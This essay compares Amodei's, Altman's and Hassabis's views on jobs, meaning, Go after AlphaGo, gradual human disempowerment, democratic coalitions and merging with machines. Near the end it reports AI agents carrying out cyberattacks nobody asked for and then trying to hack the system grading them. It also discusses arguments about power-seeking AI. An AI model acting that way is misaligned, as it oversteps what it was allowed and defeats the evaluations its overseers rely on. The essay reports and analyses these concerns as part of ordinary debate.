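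Altman's argument is a better reason to expect that people will still want each other's company than that they will be paid for it, because people don't always pay for what they care about. A grandmother treasures her granddaughter's drawings but gets them free, and she pays for insulin without caring who made it. People pay extra for a human when the person is part of what they are buying, as at a concert or a football match. This could support quite a lot of work, because if machines made most goods very cheap, people would have more money left to spend on one another. But singers and masseurs couldn't live only by paying each other, because they would also have to buy food and energy from whoever owns the machines. They could afford to do so only if the owners bought a lot of human services, or if governments taxed the owners and shared out the money.

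Amodei doubts that a preference for the human touch would protect enough jobs. He notes that many people find it easier to discuss personal problems with an AI than with a therapist, because the AI is more patient.

### Hassabis's questions

Amodei considers sharing the wealth a harder problem than finding meaning, but Hassabis said in their joint appearance at Davos in January 2026 that it might be easier than working out what happens to "the human condition". One reason he gave is that people get much of their purpose from their jobs, whereas Amodei thinks most meaning comes from relationships.

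Hassabis mostly calls on others to find the answers. At Stanford, according to McDowell, he said the world needs a new figure like the economist John Maynard Keynes, because every economic system so far has assumed scarcity, which radical abundance would end. He also said questions of meaning and purpose would need "lots of great philosophers". When the economist Tyler Cowen spoke at Google DeepMind in July 2026 about sources of meaning after AGI, he remarked on how many philosophers were in the audience (Cowen (2026), in *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*).

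Hassabis gives his fullest answer in an interview with the journalist Alex Kantrowitz, *Inside Google DeepMind’s AI Strategy*. He points out that people already do many things that aren't only for economic gain, such as art, extreme sports and polar exploration. Computers have beaten the best chess players since the 1990s, yet chess is more popular than ever, and people still watch sprinters although cars are faster. He also says humans have an "infinite capacity to adapt" because they are general intelligences. But AGI would be just as general by his own definition, so people's adaptability is a better reason to expect new hobbies than new jobs. At Davos he added exploring the stars as a source of purpose, though robots would probably do most of the exploring because they don't need air or food.

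### Go after AlphaGo

Hassabis also mentions Go, a board game in which two players compete to surround territory. In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Go professionals have therefore worked for ten years in a field where machines outperform them.

The quality of professional Go play changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) measured this in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, using the Go program KataGo to grade 5.8 million professional moves played between 1950 and 2021. Moves that took a game into a sequence nobody had played improved most. On the researchers' index, these moves were on average 0.61 points worse than other moves before the rise and only about 0.09 points worse afterwards.

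Shin and colleagues found that Go players' moves improved even when they differed from KataGo's choice. They also found improvement after move 20, when nearly every game has reached a position that no player has seen before. Both findings suggest that players did more than memorise the machine's moves. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) found that players improved after open-source programs let them study the machines' play, not after AlphaGo's debut, which suggests that they learned from AI rather than just being shocked by it.

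*AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) found that professional Go players now play more complicated games, with more unsettled areas of the board that affect one another. This trend began around 2008, with earlier programs, and peaked between 2016 and 2019. But *PGD* (2022), a dataset of professional games, shows that players increasingly copy AI's preferred moves in the first 50 moves. Many seem to have replaced traditional openings with the same new ones.

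The evidence on careers comes from shogi, or Japanese chess. In 1996 the professional player Shuji Sato said he could only pray that AI would never win, because demand for professionals would disappear. Demand did not disappear, but *AI, Ageing and Brain-Work Productivity* (2022) found that the spread of AI led players to retire earlier, while innate ability mattered less for staying active. In Go, Lee Sedol thinks AI has widened the gap between players because the best ones use it best (서울신문, *‘알파고 대국’ 10주년 맞은 이세돌 “상위 기사들이 AI 활용 잘 해*, 2026). He also wrote on Google's own blog that Go became more popular in Korea after his match against AlphaGo (*8 years later*, 2024).

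Go supports Amodei's claim that people can keep striving at something a machine does better. It is weaker evidence about job loss, because Go professionals earn their living from people who want to watch humans play, while an accountant's clients only want their tax returns to be right.

The evidence on motivation is mostly personal testimony. Shin Jin-seo, who was about 15 when AlphaGo won, grew up learning from AI and is now the world's top player. Lee retired in 2019, and *알파고로 흔들린 바둑인생* (연, 2026) reports that this was largely because AI had changed what it meant to be a Go professional. "I learned Go as an art," he told MIT Technology Review, as quoted by the user towforce in a chess forum reply to smatovic's post *Article* (2026). He added that copying moves from an answer key isn't art. Besides his rank, Lee lost the role in advancing the game that he had taken for granted, because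 other players no longer depended on a champion to show them better ways to play.

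## Control over one's life, political freedom and merging with machines

Being needed gives people power as well as purpose. A government that depends on its people for taxes, soldiers and labour can't ignore them for long, and workers can go on strike. If AI can do every job, people will need some other way to keep control over their own lives and their societies. Amodei relies on personal choice and strong democracies, and Altman on giving everyone access to the technology. Hassabis talks mostly about who should make the decisions, and how fast. In 2017 Altman also suggested that people merge with machines.

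### Biological freedom

Birth control, fertility treatment and weight-loss drugs have given people more say over their bodies. Amodei expects AI-driven biology to go much further, putting weight, appearance and reproduction "fully under people's control" and letting everyone choose "what they want to become". He hopes people will gain similar control over their mood and mental ability.

For a man whose depression resists every existing drug, this would be a clear gain in personal agency. The gain is less clear when one person's choice puts pressure on other people's. Suppose a new drug lets lawyers concentrate for 14 hours a day. A lawyer may refuse it, but her firm will soon expect her to work as long as her colleagues who take it. Amodei has a related worry, that people who reject the new technologies could fall further and further behind and become a "dystopian underclass". He thinks it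 would be wrong to coerce them, and expects most to accept the technologies eventually. Accepting the drug wouldn't solve the lawyer's problem, because she would have preferred that nobody took it.

Embryo selection raises another difficulty, because parents are using their freedom to shape somebody else's body. Amodei expects most people to accept screening for severe mental illness, and says screening for complex traits will be controversial.

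### A coalition of democracies

Amodei is much less confident about politics than about medicine. He sees no strong reason to think AI will naturally favour democracy or peace, since it also gives autocrats better propaganda and surveillance. He therefore wants a coalition of democracies to get ahead in AI by securing the supply of chips, building quickly and slowing its rivals. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority, and would share the benefits with countries that supported it. Eventually even its adversaries would do better by joining than by competing. He calls the result he hopes for an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

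In his 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei adds that members would defend one another, coordinate their safety rules and reject AI-powered repression, while each country kept authority over its own affairs. He also proposes that anyone facing legal or regulatory action by the state should have access to AI at least as capable as the government's. Otherwise, a shopkeeper disputing a tax bill could face a government with far better legal help.

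The coalition would have to hold overwhelming power without abusing it. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei ranks democracies with advanced AI second, behind the Chinese Communist Party, among the actors he fears might use AI to seize power. A fleet of drones might fire on a crowd in cases where soldiers would refuse. He would ban fully autonomous weapons from domestic use, and suggests that judges or a legal panel could hold an "off switch" for those used abroad. People outside the coalition would have less protection. They would have little say in its terms, and would have to accept them or face what Amodei calls a "superior foe".

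### Wide access and a slower route

Altman wants to give users "a lot of freedom, within broad bounds society has to decide on". He also wants people to start discussing what those bounds should be and how to define "collective alignment", meaning AI that acts on what people collectively want in the long run. He doesn't suggest how society would decide.

Cheap access to AI also doesn't give people control over it. Hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT, but they don't get a vote when OpenAI changes it. Altman writes that the industry is building "a brain for the world" that will be extremely personalised, but a user could customise her own version extensively and still have no influence over the company that trains it.

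Hassabis told the Stanford audience that economists, social scientists and people from the humanities must help decide what happens next. McDowell records that in the CERN-like laboratory Hassabis would have preferred, the best researchers would have criticised one another's ideas and tried to understand each step before taking another. He blames chatbots for making this impossible. Language turned out to be learnable from the internet, which made AI a product that companies could improve with money and engineering. The companies began to race, and so did the United States and China. Hassabis calls the result a prisoner's dilemma, because all the labs want to avoid a catastrophe but any lab that spends longer on safety falls behind the others.

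Ten more years would have given everybody else time to prepare. Governments fund and oversee CERN, so a similar laboratory might also have answered to the public. But Hassabis recommends the model for its scientific rigour, and a publicly owned AGI could make people's labour unnecessary just as a private one could. He advised the students to "double down your own agency". That's sensible career advice, but Hassabis himself couldn't prevent the race, even though he ran a leading laboratory and saw it coming.

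### How people could lose influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a danger that none of these plans fully deals with. The paper gives two reasons why economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well today. People steer these systems on purpose, for example by voting and by choosing what to buy. The systems also depend on human work and thought, so they can't drift too far from what people will tolerate. As AI replaces that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken. People without wages can't influence the economy through what they buy, and a state funded by taxes from data centres has less reason to please everyone else.

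The losses also make one another worse. A company that needs no workers can spend its wealth on shaping laws, and the new laws can make it richer. This can happen without an AI rebelling or anyone planning it, and each firm that replaces its staff may be making a reasonable decision. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss of influence could become permanent, which they would count as an existential catastrophe even if machines never suddenly seize power.

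Oil-rich countries give a rough idea of how this might go. Governments that rely on oil money often tax their citizens lightly and listen to them less. Norway is a reassuring exception, because it was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one. But Norway still needs Norwegians to teach, nurse, police and run the ministries, so its example doesn't show what would happen to a democracy that doesn't need its people's work.

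*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose power. The criticism is fair, because people who are losing their jobs can still vote, and might vote to interrupt it. Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that a "remarkable public backlash" had already made policymakers more willing to act. But people would have to notice their loss of power in time, which is difficult. Altman wrote in 2017 that "gradual processes are hard to notice", although he was describing the merging of humans and machines.

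Altman's plan to spread superintelligence widely would stop one company or country from hoarding it, but people could still lose influence. If every firm in a country had the same cheap AI, a firm that kept human managers might take a week over decisions that its competitors made in a minute. It would then have to dismiss the managers or lose its customers. After a few years, people would be making hardly any of the decisions, even though nobody had a monopoly. Altman would probably reply that society is "resilient, creative, and adapts quickly". It often has been, but when industrial workers won shorter hours and better pay, it helped a great deal that the factories couldn't run without them.

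The coalition Amodei proposes would at least preserve elections, which are one way people deliberately exercise control. But elections matter less if the winners depend on a few owners of AI for money and security.

Amodei's idea that AI systems might hand out resources to people does worst on this test. People could receive generous amounts and still have no say in how resources are divided. Even if the systems judged by human values, it would matter whose values these were and whether people could change the rules later. Earlier in *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei writes that governments should not turn over economic policy to an AI. He doesn't strictly contradict himself, because he was discussing a central planner there and here imagines a market of many AI systems. But someone whose income the systems had cut would have no more recourse against that market than against a planner. Amodei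 says that all such solutions have "tons of possible problems".

### Amodei's replies in 2026

By January 2026 Amodei had accepted the main point of the objection. He writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that democracy is "ultimately backstopped" by the economy's need for the population, and that without this leverage the social contract may stop working. He worries that this has already begun. John D. Rockefeller's fortune was about 2% of US output in his day, equivalent to about $600 billion today. Elon Musk had roughly $700 billion when Amodei was writing, before AI had had most of its effect on the economy. Amodei thinks personal fortunes could reach trillions of dollars.

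He also fears a subtler loss of personal agency, in which an AI watches people's every move and tells them exactly what to do and say. He writes that such people would be "puppeted" and might have good lives but no freedom or pride in what they achieved. The ninety-year-old whose software runs her days is in a similar position.

Amodei includes his own industry among the threats, saying that AI companies could use their products to "brainwash" their customers. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* he doubts that AI can safely be left entirely to either governments or companies, and wants checks on both. One example he gives is Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission. He also says that people's need for meaning, purpose and agency ultimately matters more than their need for income, but that policy can do little about it directly except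 buy time.

His economic remedies depend on acting early. He tells billionaires that if they don't support a well-designed tax, they will get a bad one "designed by a mob". That threat works only while the public has some power. If the owners of AI no longer need workers, and machines guard their property, they can ignore it. A tax is more likely to succeed if it passes while people still have leverage, though a later government could repeal it.

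Amodei has changed his mind about slowing AI development. In January he called it "fundamentally untenable" to stop AI or even slow it substantially, because other companies and autocratic states would carry on. In September he published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which calls on developers to slow down the improvement of their models. His reasons are that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that a swarm of AI agents had carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for, then tried to hack the system grading them. He proposes that companies let outside evaluators work inside them with the access of employees, that democracies coordinate limits on unchecked progress, and that governments then seek a global agreement. Most of the extra time would go to safety research, but he adds that society "must have a say" and needs time to deliberate.

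Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the industry police itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive suggested slowing it. A leading company could benefit from a slowdown that kept everyone in their current positions. The outside evaluators and the role for governments partly answer this objection. Amodei went further in November with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposes laws including "speed limits" to prevent AI from fully taking over the building of its successors. But he still considers a pause "infeasible and undesirable". His plan would offer something to people who want a say in how quickly AI arrives, but only a delay to those who don't want it to arrive at all.

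### Altman's argument for merging

In *The Merge*, Altman argues roughly as follows:

1. Unless humanity destroys itself first, people will build AI that surpasses them.
2. If two species both want to be dominant, and only one can be, they will come into conflict.
3. People and AI could avoid this by becoming "one team", whose members all care about one another's well-being.
4. A merge is therefore probably the best case.

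The main alternative he imagines is that humanity serves as a "biological bootloader for digital intelligence", creating its successors and then fading away. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system.

The prediction in step 1 looks much safer than it did in 2017. Altman bases it on the claim that science eventually achieves whatever physics allows, which sets no deadline. The prediction is therefore compatible with both Hassabis's ten-year delay and Amodei's speed limits.

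Step 2 is true more or less by definition, since Altman has stipulated that both sides want something only one can have. He still needs to show that AI would want dominance. Animals compete because they descend from ancestors that competed successfully, but AI systems get their aims from training. Some argue that training could produce the same result, because power helps with almost any goal, so a system trained to achieve many different goals might learn to seek power in general. Amodei thinks this argument falls well short of proof, because real models pick up a wide range of humanlike motives from human writing and don't single-mindedly pursue one goal. He does think some models could become dangerous for stranger reasons. For example, a model might decide that it is inside a video game and has to defeat all the other players.

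Altman's argument doesn't cover the possibility that an AI could attack people without having a stable goal of ruling them, or that people could gradually lose control without any attack.

A bigger problem with step 3 is that connecting people to an AI doesn't give them the same aims, just as business partners who communicate easily can still cheat each other. If an AI already cares about people, they can work as a team without an implant, and if it doesn't, an implant gives it more direct access to their brains. In both cases, it matters most that the AI cares about people, and developers would have to achieve that through alignment.

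Merging might also help by keeping people useful. If a brain implant gave an engineer the abilities of the best AI, employers would still want her, and she would keep the leverage that Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose. This is probably the strongest argument for merging, although Altman doesn't make it. But merging would keep her useful only if she and the AI did better together than the AI did alone, and powerful AI would think so much faster than she does that she might mostly slow it down.

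The word "merge" obscures some of these problems. Altman says it could mean electrodes in the brain, or that "we could all just become really close friends with a chatbot". When he says the merge has already started, he means that phones and search engines influence what people do and think. They do, but a merge would prevent a conflict between people and machines only if it aligned their interests, and nothing of that kind had started in 2017.

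Altman's own account of the first stage of the merge is fairly bleak. He writes that he became "extremely addicted to the internet", lost much of his attention span and was angry more often, while doing less about the things that angered him. He says people still have to work out what a successful merge would look like. In 2017 he treated social media feeds as an early stage of the merge, which he presented as humanity's best-case scenario. But in *The Gentle Singularity* he uses them as his example of misaligned AI, because they exploit people's short-term impulses at the expense of their long-term preferences.

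### Plugging in by choice

By 2025 Altman was describing a much gentler merge. He writes that it "happens slowly" and that many people will live much as they did before, though some will probably decide to "plug in". He no longer mentions rival species, and he now puts solving alignment first.

The new version of the merge is easier to accept, partly because people can refuse it. But it can't serve the old version's purpose, because if humanity had to merge with AI to avoid a conflict, a few enthusiasts merging wouldn't be enough. And if plugging in makes people much more capable, those who refuse could end up like the lawyer who won't take the drug.

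Altman has since co-founded Merge Labs, which is developing brain-computer interfaces, devices that pass signals directly between a brain and a computer. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026), published on 15 January, announced that OpenAI, which Altman runs, was joining the company's first funding round. It lists him among the co-founders "in a personal capacity". OpenAI didn't say how much it invested. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI invests in brain-computer interface developer Merge Labs* (2026) cites press reports of $250 million and $252 million for the whole round, which included other investors.

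According to OpenAI, Merge Labs' long-term mission is "bridging biological and artificial intelligence" to increase people's ability, agency and experience. Merge Labs hopes to combine biology, devices and AI to carry far more information to and from the brain. OpenAI will work with it on AI models for the research, and describes brain-computer interfaces as a natural way for anyone to use AI. The announcement does not mention avoiding a war between species.

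Such a device could give a paralysed man much more control over his life. How much would depend partly on the software, because OpenAI expects AI to "interpret intent" from limited and noisy signals. When he writes to his daughter, for example, the system may have to guess the second half of a sentence. A good guess would let him say what he wants to, but if the guess is fluent and wrong, he may find it easier to accept than to correct. After a few years, it could be hard to tell how much of his correspondence was his own.

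At Stanford, Hassabis described the first AGI systems as tools. He didn't discuss merging, but his description suggests a future that Altman left out in 2017, in which people neither merge with machines nor are replaced by them.

Amodei's hopes for brain technology are mainly about health and mood, but he also discusses a more extreme kind of merging, mind uploading, or copying the workings of a person's brain into software. In *Machines of Loving Grace* he calls it "almost certainly possible in principle" but probably too difficult, technically and socially, to achieve in the five to ten years after powerful AI arrives. In 2026 he wrote that uploads might someday help people escape their physical limits, but that they also carry risks he finds "disquieting". He doesn't name the risks, but one is a loss of agency, since whoever ran the computer could pause an uploaded woman, copy her or edit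 her memories, possibly without her ever finding out.
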